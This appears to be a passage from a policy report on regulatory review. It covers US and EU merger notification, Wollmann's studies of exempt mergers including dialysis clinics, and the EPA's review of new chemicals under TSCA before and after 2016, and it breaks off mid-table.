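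The Commission almost never lets a deadline pass. Before the formal notification, the companies send officials a draft and answer questions about it, for a few weeks in simple cases and sometimes for many months in difficult ones. The waiting period starts only when the notification is complete, and the Commission can declare it incomplete. It can also suspend the deadline if a company fails to supply information that the Commission has formally demanded. Companies accept this long preparation because officials who feel rushed can open an in-depth investigation. For harmless deals, the Commission uses a simplified procedure and issues a short decision.

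An American official who has no concerns about a deal can let the waiting period run out, whereas a European Commission official still has to issue a decision. The Commission avoids tacit approval largely by moving part of the review to a stage that has no deadline. This protects against wrong clearances, but it means the official length of a review understates how long the companies waited.

### What a heavier load does

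In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), companies reported 2,006 deals to the American agencies. Of the 1,944 deals in which the agencies could have issued second requests, they opened an initial investigation in 189 (9.7 per cent) and issued second requests in 41 (2.1 per cent). They took action against 18 mergers, including two that the companies either did not have to report or had not reported.

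The agencies investigated large deals more often, sending second requests in 4 of the 19 deals worth over $10 billion but only 4 of the 542 worth less than $300 million. Size is easy to read off a form, and a big merger can do more damage, but a small one can still give a company control of a local or specialised market.

The figures below come from the same annual report. The percentages exclude deals in which the agencies had no power to issue a second request.

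| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Early terminations granted / requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 / 1,133 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 / 2,124 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 / 1,345 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 / 780 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 / 858 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 / 911 |

Reported deals more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, while second requests rose by 38 per cent. In 2022 the agencies handled nearly twice as many deals as in 2020 but issued one fewer second request. At the 2020 rate, they would have issued about 104 second requests in 2021 and 92 in 2022, 83 more in total than they did.

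The two agencies responded differently to the change in the number of deals. The FTC's second requests rose from 23 to 43 in 2021 and then fell back to 25, while the Antitrust Division's barely changed, going from 25 to 23 to 22.

These figures fit the idea that a busy regulator lets more deals through by default, just as patent examiners with less time grant more patents. But they do not show that the agencies missed 83 harmful mergers, because a boom may bring in a larger share of harmless deals. The second-request rate was also low in 2023, after the surge (2.1 per cent), and in 2018, an ordinary year (2.2 per cent), so it moves for reasons other than workload. Staff at both agencies also look through the filings to decide what to investigate, so a deal without a second request may still have been read.

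Funding for reviewers does not automatically rise with the number of deals. The FTC's antitrust spending fell from $239 million in 2024 to $218 million in 2025, and the Antitrust Division's fell from $272 million to $244 million. Merger filing fees brought in $564 million in 2025, more than the two agencies' combined antitrust spending. The preliminary count for fiscal 2026 is 2,555 deals. Robinson notes that preliminary counts can shrink when the agencies finalise them, as the 2025 count did by about 4.5 per cent. A similar reduction would still leave the 2026 total the highest since 2022.

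### The 2021 surge and the warning letters

Companies reported 57 deals in May 2020, early in the pandemic. They reported 400 that November and 575 in November 2021.

The agencies responded first by suspending early termination in February 2021. They described the suspension as temporary and brief, but it lasted four years. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024 they granted 8 of 2,983 requests. The few grants in 2022 came after settlements or partly answered second requests, according to Allen & Overy's *Overview of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2022*. Officials no longer had to clear harmless deals one at a time, because those deals could go ahead once the 30 days ended. But companies with obviously harmless deals had to wait the full 30 days, an unnecessary delay that was small for each deal but affected thousands of them. The agencies resumed early termination in February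 2025. They granted 29 per cent of that fiscal year's requests, compared with 73 to 81 per cent before the suspension, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*.

On 3 August 2021 the FTC announced that it had begun sending standard letters to companies whose deals it could not fully investigate in time. The letters told them that the investigation remained open, that the agency might later find the deal unlawful, and that they would close it "at their own risk".

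The letters had no legal effect. A company that received one could still complete its merger when the waiting period ended, as Mondaq's *One Bite at the Apple or Two* points out, and companies could face a challenge years later with or without a letter. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients in *FTC Now Sending Warning Letters When It Does Not Finish Merger Reviews* (2021) that such challenges had been "extremely rare" and that the letters did not in themselves make them more likely.

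Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner at the FTC, objected that the letters broke a bargain. She argued that companies accept the expense and delay of notification because they get "repose", a reasonable confidence that the government will leave the deal alone afterwards. For the same reason, some tell the agencies about deals they don't have to report. She warned that keeping investigations open whenever filings surged would take away that confidence and might discourage good mergers along with bad ones. Wilson also doubted that the workload was to blame. Companies had reported an average of 359 deals a month between 1996 and 2000, compared with 273 in the year before the letters, and the Antitrust Division did not seem to be having trouble.

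Her comparison with the 1990s is weaker than it looks, because Congress raised the reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million in 2000, which took many small deals out of the count. The Antitrust Division's apparent ease is also hard to interpret, since it issued slightly fewer second requests during the surge. But she was right that the letters gave the FTC an open-ended review that Congress had not provided. A second request also delays a deal, but it obliges the agency to read what it asked for and act within 30 days, whereas the letters placed no obligation on the agency.

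Companies kept making deals in the short run, despite fears that they would stop. There were 575 in November 2021, three months after the letters began. Cheap borrowing may have outweighed the added worry, or companies may have shared Paul, Weiss's view that little had changed.

Then FTC chair Lina Khan and commissioner Rebecca Slaughter blamed a merger boom, "scant resources" and strict statutory deadlines. *Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021) quotes that explanation and disputes it. After the 2021 figures came out, Khan, Slaughter and a third commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, asked Congress for more money and more time to review deals, Legal Dive reported. Both sides agreed that the agency should go to Congress for any extension of the review deadlines, but they disagreed about whether it needed one.

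The FTC declined to say how many pre-consummation warning letters it had sent, according to White & Case's *Federal Trade Commission's Pre-Consummation Warning Letters Signal New Risk*. That number would have been the most direct measure of how often the waiting period ended before the agency finished its review. Without it, nobody outside the agency can tell how many deals closed while officials still had questions.

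### Going back to Instagram and WhatsApp

The FTC's case against Meta is the best-known attempt to challenge a merger after the waiting period has ended. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both purchases. It issued a second request for Instagram and closed that investigation without taking action, so the deal went through after close review, not because the agency ran out of time.

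In December 2020 the agency sued, arguing that Facebook had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying companies that might have become rivals. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because it offered little to show that Facebook had a monopoly, but let an amended version proceed in 2022. After hearing more than six weeks of testimony in spring 2025, he ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

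In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, not just that Facebook had one when it bought Instagram. The statute the agency relied on lets it seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

By 2025 the market had changed. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users at the start of 2025. Americans now spend only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. They mostly watch short videos by strangers, as they do on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg therefore put all four apps in one market, in which Meta's share was too small for a monopoly. He acknowledged that separating social networking from social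 media "once might have made sense".

Boasberg decided only which market Meta competes in and whether it has a monopoly there, not whether the FTC should have stopped the purchases in 2012 and 2014. Meta maintains that the purchases were good for users, and Instagram may have grown as it did because Facebook owned it. There is no independent Instagram to compare it with, since it has had the same owner for more than a decade.

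The FTC also had to prove more in 2025 than it would have before the purchases closed. To block a merger in advance, it has to show that the deal may substantially lessen competition. But it sued Meta under the law against monopolies, so it had to prove an existing monopoly. In August 2025, the agency sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves. After a hearing of several days, the court issued a preliminary injunction and the companies dropped the deal.

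More than 40 states jointly sued Facebook over the same purchases on the same day as the FTC, and Boasberg dismissed their case because they had waited too long. That defence does not apply to the federal government, so the FTC could sue eight years after the Instagram deal, but the market had changed in the meantime.

The FTC has appealed. It told the appeals court that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). This matters beyond Meta, because otherwise a defendant with a fading monopoly can gain from a slow court case. The appeal was still under way in October 2026 (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*). Even if the FTC wins, it would still have to deal with the fact that TikTok had already been in the country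 for two years when it sued.

### How much a notice should contain

Officials have 30 days to choose which deals to investigate, and they depend on what the companies put in the notice. For nearly 50 years, the American form required mostly existing documents and basic data about the deal and the companies. On 10 February 2025, the agencies replaced it with a longer form that required more detail about the deal, who owned and controlled the businesses, and the markets in which they competed with each other.

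The agencies argued that the old form gave them too little information to review modern mergers. A deal between two software companies may look harmless if the form gives only their industry codes, and officials could then spend much of the 30 days finding out what the products do. If they had a description of the overlap on day one, they could send a second request sooner or drop the matter.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2025, arguing that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not shown that the benefits of the expanded filing requirements justified the cost. About 98 per cent of reported deals never receive a second request, so most of the extra work would fall on companies whose deals the agencies do not investigate in depth. When officials have doubts about a deal, they can already demand more information through a second request.

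The FTC estimated that the new form took an average of 68 more hours to complete, and up to 121 more for a buyer that competed with its target or supplied it. That is modest beside a deal worth at least $126 million and a fee of at least $30,000, though companies also complained of the delay before they could file. The business groups' objection about benefits was stronger, because there is little evidence either way. The share of deals that drew a second request fell from 3.0 per cent in 2024 to 2.1 per cent in 2025, as one would expect if fuller notices settled doubts earlier. But a new administration had taken office three weeks before the form took effect, and *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart) points out that it was more willing to settle cases. One year's figures can't separate the effect of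 the form from that of the new administration.

On 12 February 2026 a federal district court in Texas struck down the new form. The FTC appealed, but the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal, so the agencies went back to the old form. Companies may still use the new, longer form. The companies that officials most want to hear more from are unlikely to do so, for the same reason that firms with something to hide are unlikely to consult the Korean ministry.

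In March 2026 the agencies asked the public whether the longer form had served its purpose and how to improve it. They are considering a new rule whatever the appeals court decides, and say they want to reduce the burden on deals that raise no problem. But officials use the form to find out which deals those are. A short form for everyone, with extra questions only for companies that report a competing product, would spare most filers the extra questions, but it would rely on companies to report competing products honestly.

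Some companies have not been honest in their notices. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the private equity firm KKR, alleging that it had broken the HSR Act in at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022, the two busiest years since the threshold rose. Cooley's *DOJ Announces 'Historic' $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) summarises the allegations that KKR altered documents in its filings for eight deals, left out required documents for ten and failed to file at all for two. An altered document can hide a problem during the 30-day waiting period, and an official who sees no sign of a problem has no reason to send a second request. In August 2026 KKR agreed to pay $250 million, more than twenty times any earlier penalty under the Act but well below the $650 million or more that the law allowed. The settlement faces a court deadline on 22 December 2026.

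## Mergers exempt from notification: what firms did when no notice was required

Most merging companies in the United States file no notice, because their deals are too small for the HSR Act to cover. They have no waiting period and can close the day they sign, so the regulator's silence has no legal meaning. Officials keep their full power to sue over an exempt deal of any size, before or after it closes. In principle, the exemption only spares small companies some paperwork. Thomas Wollmann, an economist now at Boston University, has tested in two studies whether that is true in practice.

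### The 2001 rise in the threshold

In February 2001, the threshold for reporting mergers rose from $15 million to $50 million under a law Congress passed in 2000. The rules on which mergers are illegal stayed the same, so any later change in what the agencies or the companies did probably came from the missing notices. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses this change to compare "newly exempt" deals, which companies had to report only before 2001, with larger deals that they had to report throughout. The yearly averages below come from the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) and leave out 2001.

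| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notices | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: completed mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Always reportable deals: notices | 1,240 | 950 |
| Always reportable deals: completed mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Always reportable deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |

Before the change, the agencies' investigations of newly exempt deals equalled about 7.5 per cent of the number of such deals completed. Afterwards the figure was under 1 per cent. For larger deals, it rose only from 19 to 20 per cent. The 12 investigations a year after the change are an estimate, because Wollmann had only the Justice Department's count of investigations into unreported deals and doubled it to allow for the FTC. No plausible correction would bring the number back near 160.

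The table also shows fewer small mergers after 2001, but mergers of all sizes fell when the stock market bubble of the late 1990s burst, so a simple before-and-after comparison reveals little about the exemption's effect. Wollmann instead used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. He split the newly exempt deals into mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, and all the rest. The two groups rose and fell together until 2001, after which same-industry mergers pulled well ahead. No such gap opened among deals that were always reportable, so a general increase in companies' interest in buying rivals is unlikely to explain it.

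He estimated that the change led to about 324 extra same-industry mergers a year. He still found a rise of roughly a fifth when he dropped every deal over $150 million, to make the groups he compared more alike, and of roughly a quarter when he dropped the software industry.

The agencies had blocked an average of only 13 mergers a year before 2001, so the loss of those blocks cannot explain the hundreds of extra mergers a year that followed the removal of notification. Wollmann attributes the increase to lost deterrence. Competitors who expect officials to see their deal and stop it don't propose it, and after 2001 owners of small companies had much less reason to expect this.

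Wollmann's first study probably undercounted the effect. It left out the roughly 60 per cent of American mergers that have no published price, because he could not tell whether they were exempt. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), he found the same split among these deals after 2001, with same-industry mergers rising somewhat more than in the first study. Deals with undisclosed terms also grew nearly 50 per cent relative to deals with published ones. Lawyers commonly warn clients that an announcement can alert the agencies to a deal they would otherwise miss, and companies appear to have taken the advice. This matters for the agencies' power to act later, because officials who receive no notice depend heavily on the press.

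### What the first study could not show

A rise in mergers between companies in the same industry does not by itself show harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted Wollmann's method and the fall in investigations but disputed how people interpreted them. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, even if they were funeral homes a thousand miles apart. These codes are far broader than the markets a court would recognise. Stapp cites work on 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, in 52 of which the affected market was less than a hundredth of the industry.

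Stapp also pointed out that the extra mergers might have been good ones that the cost of filing, or fear of a mistaken challenge, had held back. And blocked mergers were too rare before and after 2001 for the data to show whether actual enforcement had changed. Wollmann had conceded much of this, writing that his findings did not favour one policy over another, since higher thresholds might free staff for more important cases.

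### Dialysis clinics

His second study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*, examines dialysis, an industry where he could measure both competition and harm. Dialysis clinics filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients usually go three times a week for about four hours each time, so they choose a clinic near home, and a local market may have only two clinics. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on the quality of care.

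Because each clinic is worth only $3 million to $5 million, a chain could buy a dozen of them, including its only rivals in several towns, without filing a notice. In an example from the working-paper version (Wollmann 2020, revised 2021), clinics sell for $4 million each and the notification threshold is $75 million, so a buyer of 20 clinics must report them all but a buyer of 18 doesn't have to report any.

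Between 1996 and 2017 about 4,000 clinics changed hands, and about half of those purchases were reportable. The FTC stopped around 300. It rarely had to block a whole merger, because it could instead require the companies to sell the clinics in the worst-affected towns, a remedy called divestiture.

Wollmann used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in percentage points, to measure how much each purchase would concentrate its local market. Merging two firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. Merging two of ten equal firms adds 200 points, and merging two of three equal firms adds about 2,200.

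When companies had to report a purchase, regulators almost never required a divestiture if the buyer had no clinic nearby, but they required one in nearly 90 per cent of cases where the purchase would have increased market concentration most. For exempt purchases, the divestiture rate stayed close to zero, even where one company ended up owning every clinic in the market. Other things equal, exemption cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 per cent.

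The FTC seems to have treated similar deals alike when it knew about them. In the working paper, Wollmann looked only at deals the agency certainly knew about and found that larger mergers led to no more divestitures than smaller ones. Exempt purchases also threatened local competition about as much on average as reported ones. These findings are evidence against the idea that the agency prefers to pursue big companies and would have ignored small deals anyway.

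After exempt purchases that greatly concentrated a market, patients' yearly survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent, and the share who went into hospital rose by 4 points from 64 per cent. Patients' health had been stable in the years before those purchases. Reported purchases showed no such link between concentration and health, as one would expect if the FTC had already made the companies sell the clinics that would have concentrated a market.

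### The estimate of what universal notice would be worth

Wollmann then estimated what would have happened if companies had had to report every dialysis merger. He used a structural model, a set of equations describing how patients and clinics make choices. He estimated the model's parameters from the data, then used it to simulate that scenario.

In the working paper, patients choose among nearby clinics according to distance, quality and the number of machines. They would travel about three extra miles for one more percentage point of survival. Clinics choose their quality to make the most profit. Suppose a clinic has a share *s* of local patients, receives a fixed price *P* per treatment and spends *c* on it. A small improvement in care raises its share by Δ*s* and its cost per treatment by Δ*c*. The clinic keeps improving until the profit on new patients equals the extra cost of treating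 the old ones:

(*P* − *c*) × Δ*s* = *s* × Δ*c*

If a clinic's owner buys the clinic across town, some of the patients attracted by higher quality will come from there, and the owner was already earning money on them. Raising quality then brings in less additional profit, so the owner cuts quality, even without intending harm, until the gain from raising it once again equals the cost.

The model assumes that mergers do not change prices or the number of machines, and that the FTC would have treated the exempt deals as it treated reported ones with the same effect on the local market. It values a year of life at $100,000 in 1998 dollars. It also assumes that companies abandon any merger with an average chance of divestiture above 50 per cent, since they spend heavily on lawyers and accountants before filing. Wollmann thinks the true cut-off is probably below 10 per cent, so this assumption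 understates deterrence.

The working paper uses 2007 as an example. By then, requiring notice of every merger would have prevented about 259 clinic purchases in 159 markets with just under 80,000 patients. Average survival across the clinics in those markets would have been 1.2 points higher, saving about 920 years of life, worth $109 million, in that year alone.

In the final version, the expected benefits of universal notice are about $2.1 billion and the cost to the government is about $10 million. Deterrence accounts for much of the gap, because a merger that nobody proposes needs no investigation. In the working paper, deterrence stops about three-quarters of the deals that would otherwise have reached the expensive stage. First-stage review is also cheap. Over those years the FTC's notification office spent $3.5 million to $6 million a year and handled about 2,000 mergers annually,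 or at most about $3,000 per merger.

The totals are sensitive to the modelling. The 2021 version estimated benefits of $3.6 billion to $4.7 billion and costs of $0.3 million to $49 million. Still, the lower benefit estimate in the final version is more than forty times the highest cost estimate in the 2021 version, so only a very large error would reverse the conclusion. The totals exclude companies' filing costs, which Wollmann thinks a short form for small deals would keep low.

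A regulator thinking of copying the idea should look harder at the model's assumption that the FTC forces a sale in nearly every seriously harmful case it hears about, since this is what keeps companies away from bad deals. If the FTC let most notices lapse unread, companies would learn that, and both the saving from deterrence and the benefits would shrink. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) similarly objects to wider merger reporting because, without significantly more staff, officials reading small filings will have less time for the most problematic deals. Wollmann accepts in his working paper that wider notice without a bigger budget would either pull staff from other cases or leave the new filings unexamined, but his figures show that the extra budget could be small.

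### Whether dialysis is a special case

The dialysis study meets most of Stapp's objections to the earlier one. It defines markets roughly as counties, and the results hold when Wollmann instead draws a 20-mile circle around each clinic. It has hundreds of divestitures, compared with a handful of blocked mergers in the first study, and it measures harm directly in deaths and hospital stays.

The dialysis evidence doesn't settle whether other industries behave the same way. According to Wollmann's working paper, the effect would be weaker where new competitors can enter quickly, because a local monopoly wouldn't last, or where informed customers can complain to the authorities. Entering the dialysis market is slow. When the health company Kaiser applied to open on the Hawaiian island of Maui, where a rival had a monopoly, the process took nearly four years. Large insurers may complain in other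 parts of health care, but a dialysis patient may not know that the clinic has a new owner.

The Becker Friedman Institute's *Roll Up Houston* describes how USAP, a company that owns anaesthesia practices, bought a series of them in Texas in deals exempt from notification. Prices rose substantially after each purchase, and the FTC sued in 2023. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries that the 2001 change affected more with those it affected less. It reports a shift towards same-industry deals and repeat buyers, but also towards larger deals, and the pattern differs sharply between goods and services. So the 2001 change probably had an effect outside health care, but there is no good estimate of how large that effect was across the economy or how much of it was harmful.

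Large dialysis chains lower quality at the clinics they buy whether or not competition falls, for example by replacing nurses with less-skilled technicians, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How acquisitions affect firm behavior and performance*. Wollmann estimates a separate effect for each chain to account for this, so his 2 points should reflect only lost competition.

*The Effects of Dialysis Firm Consolidation on Patient Health* (Mahajan, Rubli and Garrido, 2026) compares counties with and without mergers, using 30 years of data and 856 mergers. Deaths rose by about 4 per cent in the year of a merger because the new owners closed clinics and patients missed treatments. In later years, patients spent less time in hospital. Changes in market concentration did not predict either effect.

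Wollmann and Mahajan's team studied different questions, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Mahajan and her colleagues pool exempt mergers with reported ones, and in the reported ones the FTC had already forced the sale of many clinics in concentrated markets. Pooling them could hide a link between concentration and health that exists only where nobody intervened. Wollmann gives the same explanation for why an earlier study of large chains found no harm. The Mahajan team's finding about closures is harder to explain this way. If disrupted treatment causes many of the deaths, a notice that covers only market shares would not alert officials to them, and the benefit of universal notice would depend on what information the form required.

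### Deals arranged to stay exempt

Wollmann's studies mostly concern companies whose deals were small anyway, but some companies appear to have made their deals look smaller. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the reporting threshold.

The buyer and owner of a private company can lower its stated price by moving part of the payment elsewhere. Suppose the notification threshold is $126 million and they agree that the business is worth $130 million. They can write $120 million into the contract and make up the difference with a well-paid job for the owner or a bonus that depends on later sales. Kepler and colleagues found that deals just under the threshold tended to have terms of this kind. After these deals, the buyers' profit margins and prices rose, and so did those of their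 competitors. If the buyers had only become more efficient, one would expect their competitors to lose business.

Wollmann saw no such bunching in his 2019 data, where 293 deals were priced at exactly $50 million and only a handful just above or below. Any manipulation there is hard to see, because people like round numbers and Congress had picked one as the threshold.

Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied publicly listed targets, whose prices are hard to disguise. They found no bunching of deals just below the threshold, which fits the idea that the private deals were doctored. But among 201 mergers within $10 million of the threshold, companies that merged just below it went on to spend less on research and obtain fewer patents than those just above. The effect came from buyers that had not yet been through a notified merger. Exempt deals by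 companies that had already filed for one did not show the same decline, which suggests that companies behave differently when they think officials know who they are. The sample is small, but the companies on either side of the threshold were otherwise similar.

Rule 801.90 forbids companies from arranging a deal to escape notice. Officials disregard any such device and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes an early example. In autumn 1987 Beazer, a British construction group, was planning to take over the American company Koppers. It bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million threshold for notification. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions in which no partner held half, so that no single company controlled the new buyer.

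Such cases are rare, perhaps because officials have to discover the deal and then show why the companies structured it that way. Wollmann noticed about 20 sales of a single dialysis clinic from one big chain to another that increased concentration in their local markets unusually sharply. This pattern would fit chains buying rivals in pieces to stay under the threshold, though he did not claim to have shown that they did.

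### Exempt by size, or by the firm's own account

These deals were exempt because their price was below a published threshold, not because a company had judged them harmless. A chain that bought the only other clinic in town for $4 million made no false statement and broke no filing rule. A provider using the AI Act's exemption, by contrast, has to decide that its system poses no significant risk, write down why and register.

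Wollmann's 90 per cent therefore can't be used to predict the results of self-classification. Self-classification could work better, since a firm that must sign a written judgement may hesitate to sign a false one. It could also work worse, because a size threshold exempts good and bad deals alike, whereas a firm that classifies itself has the strongest reason to claim the exemption when the strict rules would burden it most. Two narrower findings do carry over. The FTC had full legal power over exempt dialysis deals but almost never used it, because it didn't know about them. Companies also changed which deals they attempted once they knew that officials would not hear of them.

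The dispute over Nvidia and Groq is closer to self-classification. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to a non-exclusive licence for technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and other senior staff. Press reports valued the arrangement at about $20 billion. Groq continued as a separate company with its own cloud service. American merger rules generally do not treat a non-exclusive licence or the hiring of employees as buying a company or its assets. A deal in this form can therefore fall outside the notification system at any price, depending on how the companies characterise it.

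The argument in 2026 has been over whether Nvidia in substance bought Groq. Nvidia got the technology and the people who understood it, which is most of what a buyer of a chip designer wants. But Groq kept a business that Nvidia may not have wanted, and a company can have ordinary commercial reasons for taking a licence. Rule 801.90 depends on the purpose of a deal, which outsiders can seldom see. This deal was widely reported because it was worth $20 billion, but the agencies might never learn of a licence-and-hire arrangement worth $30 million.

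## New chemicals in the United States: approval by default until 2016, by decision since

The small mergers in Wollmann's studies escaped review because nobody had to report them. Since 1979, companies have had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making or importing a new industrial chemical in the United States. Until June 2016, a company could start production if the EPA did nothing for 90 days. Now it has to wait until the EPA makes a finding about the chemical's risk, however long that takes. The EPA has therefore worked under both defaults, with the same 90-day deadline.

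### Ninety days and no required tests

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers most industrial chemicals, but not pesticides, food, drugs or cosmetics. A company must send the EPA a "premanufacture notice" at least 90 days before it starts producing a new chemical. The notice must describe the chemical, its intended uses, how and in what quantity the company will make it, and how people and the environment might be exposed to it, and include any test results the company already has. Under the original law, the company could go ahead if the EPA did not act within the 90 days, as makers of food packaging materials still can if the FDA does not act in time.

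The law did not require the company to test the chemical first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data, and that most included no test data of any kind. Some tests took more than a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies also had to hand over the results of any tests they ran, which gave them another reason not to test.

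The EPA could require tests by rule only if it found that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies would make large quantities of it and people or the environment would have substantial exposure. Such rules took far longer than 90 days. For a new chemical, the EPA could act faster by ordering the company to restrict or stop production until it supplied the information. To issue such an order, the EPA had to find that it lacked information and that there was either a possible unreasonable risk or large-scale production and exposure.

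Suppose a company notifies the EPA on 1 March that it plans to make a few tonnes a year of a new paint solvent, and submits no test results. The quantity is too small to justify an order by itself, so officials have to argue that the untested solvent may be dangerous. If they can't do so by 30 May, production starts in June.

By 2005, companies had notified the EPA of 32,000 new chemicals, and the agency's reviews had led to some action on just over 3,500 of them, or 11 per cent. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after officials said they planned to impose controls. The EPA issued orders on more than 1,200 chemicals, requiring workplace protections or toxicity tests once production reached a certain level. For about 570, it required a new notice before anyone put the chemical to a significant new use. It issued rules against an unreasonable risk for only four chemicals,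 all in 1984.

The EPA acted on 11 per cent of notices, whereas 2 or 3 per cent of reported mergers draw a second request. The notice gave officials a chance to intervene, and many companies dropped a chemical when the EPA asked for tests. But the agency's decisions rested largely on the company's own forecasts. Unless the EPA had issued a rule on new uses, the company did not have to keep to the quantity or uses in its notice, so the solvent maker could produce 500 tonnes for household sprays two years later without telling the agency.

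The EPA could do little about a chemical once it was on sale. To restrict one, it had to show with substantial evidence that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, weigh the economic effects and choose the least burdensome remedy. By 2005 it had used this power on only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, most recently in 1990, and a court had overturned its ban on asbestos. So once the 90 days ran out, the company had something close to permanent permission. Companies that merge in the United States after the waiting period have less protection, since the agencies can still sue on much the same grounds as before.

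### Predicting toxicity from structure

Without test results, EPA officials compared each new chemical with tested chemicals that had similar molecular structures. If a new solvent resembled one known to damage the liver, they suspected it would do the same. They combined this prediction with the expected uses and exposure, then either dropped the chemical from review or looked at it more closely. About 20 per cent of notices got the full review.

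The method depends on finding a suitable related chemical. GAO reported that it was weakest for general health effects, where the EPA often lacked one. In 1993, the EPA and the European Union checked the method by comparing the EPA's predictions with test data that companies had submitted in Europe, where the rules required a basic set of tests. Accuracy varied by property. The EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but poorer at identifying those that break down readily. GAO attributed this partly to the fact that the EPA's model predicted whether a chemical would eventually break down, while the European test measured whether it did so quickly.

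PPG Industries checked predictions for polymers in 2001. The predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for effects on the growth of algae. These checks are useful, but they do not show whether the method would catch a chemical that causes cancer or birth defects after years of exposure.

The EPA told GAO that it made cautious assumptions, so a false alarm was more likely than a missed danger. It based this claim on limited validation studies and acknowledged that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory purposes. A missed danger is also harder to discover, because officials may request tests that prove them wrong about a chemical they flag, but nobody has to test one they drop. The EPA could have learned from tests showing that chemicals were safe, but companies generally did not have to submit such results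 for chemicals already on sale.

### A finding on every chemical

Congress amended TSCA on 22 June 2016, with almost unanimous support. The EPA must now make a formal finding on every new chemical before production starts. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If the EPA lacks enough information or finds that there may be an unreasonable risk, it must issue an order, which can restrict production or forbid it until the company has done tests. The EPA can therefore now act on a lack of information alone, without any evidence of danger.

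According to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made risk determinations on about 20 per cent of submissions before the 2016 amendment and "dropped" the other 80 per cent, which then went to market. The agency estimates that the amendment increased its workload roughly fivefold.

Congress does not seem to have expected this. Michal Freedhoff worked on the amendment as a congressional aide and later ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden. In *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D* (2026), she recalled that the EPA had advised Congress the changes would only write its existing practice into law. Some of the reviewers had heard the same and were shocked when they read the final text.

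She also explained that the 80 per cent included some chemicals that officials had looked at quickly and felt confident were safe, and others that they knew too little about to act on before the 90 days ran out. Many had in effect been informally approved, but nobody has published a count of each kind, so the 80 per cent can't be used to estimate how many chemicals passed because the regulator ran out of time.

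The table gives the EPA's outcomes for full notices under the new law, by fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Not allowed, or not until tested | Withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80 | 271 | 6 | 128 | 485 |
| 2018 | 42 | 151 | 0 | 69 | 262 |
| 2019 | 267 | 79 | 2 | 54 | 402 |
| 2020 | 177 | 92 | 1 | 49 | 319 |
| 2021 | 79 | 53 | 4 | 48 | 184 |
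| 2022 | 34 | 83 | 0 | 30 | 147 |
| 2023 | 20 | 86 | 0 | 39 | 145 |
| 2024 | 40 | 132 | 10 | 34 | 216 |
| 2025, to 1 August | 25 | 87 | 0 | 14 | 126 |

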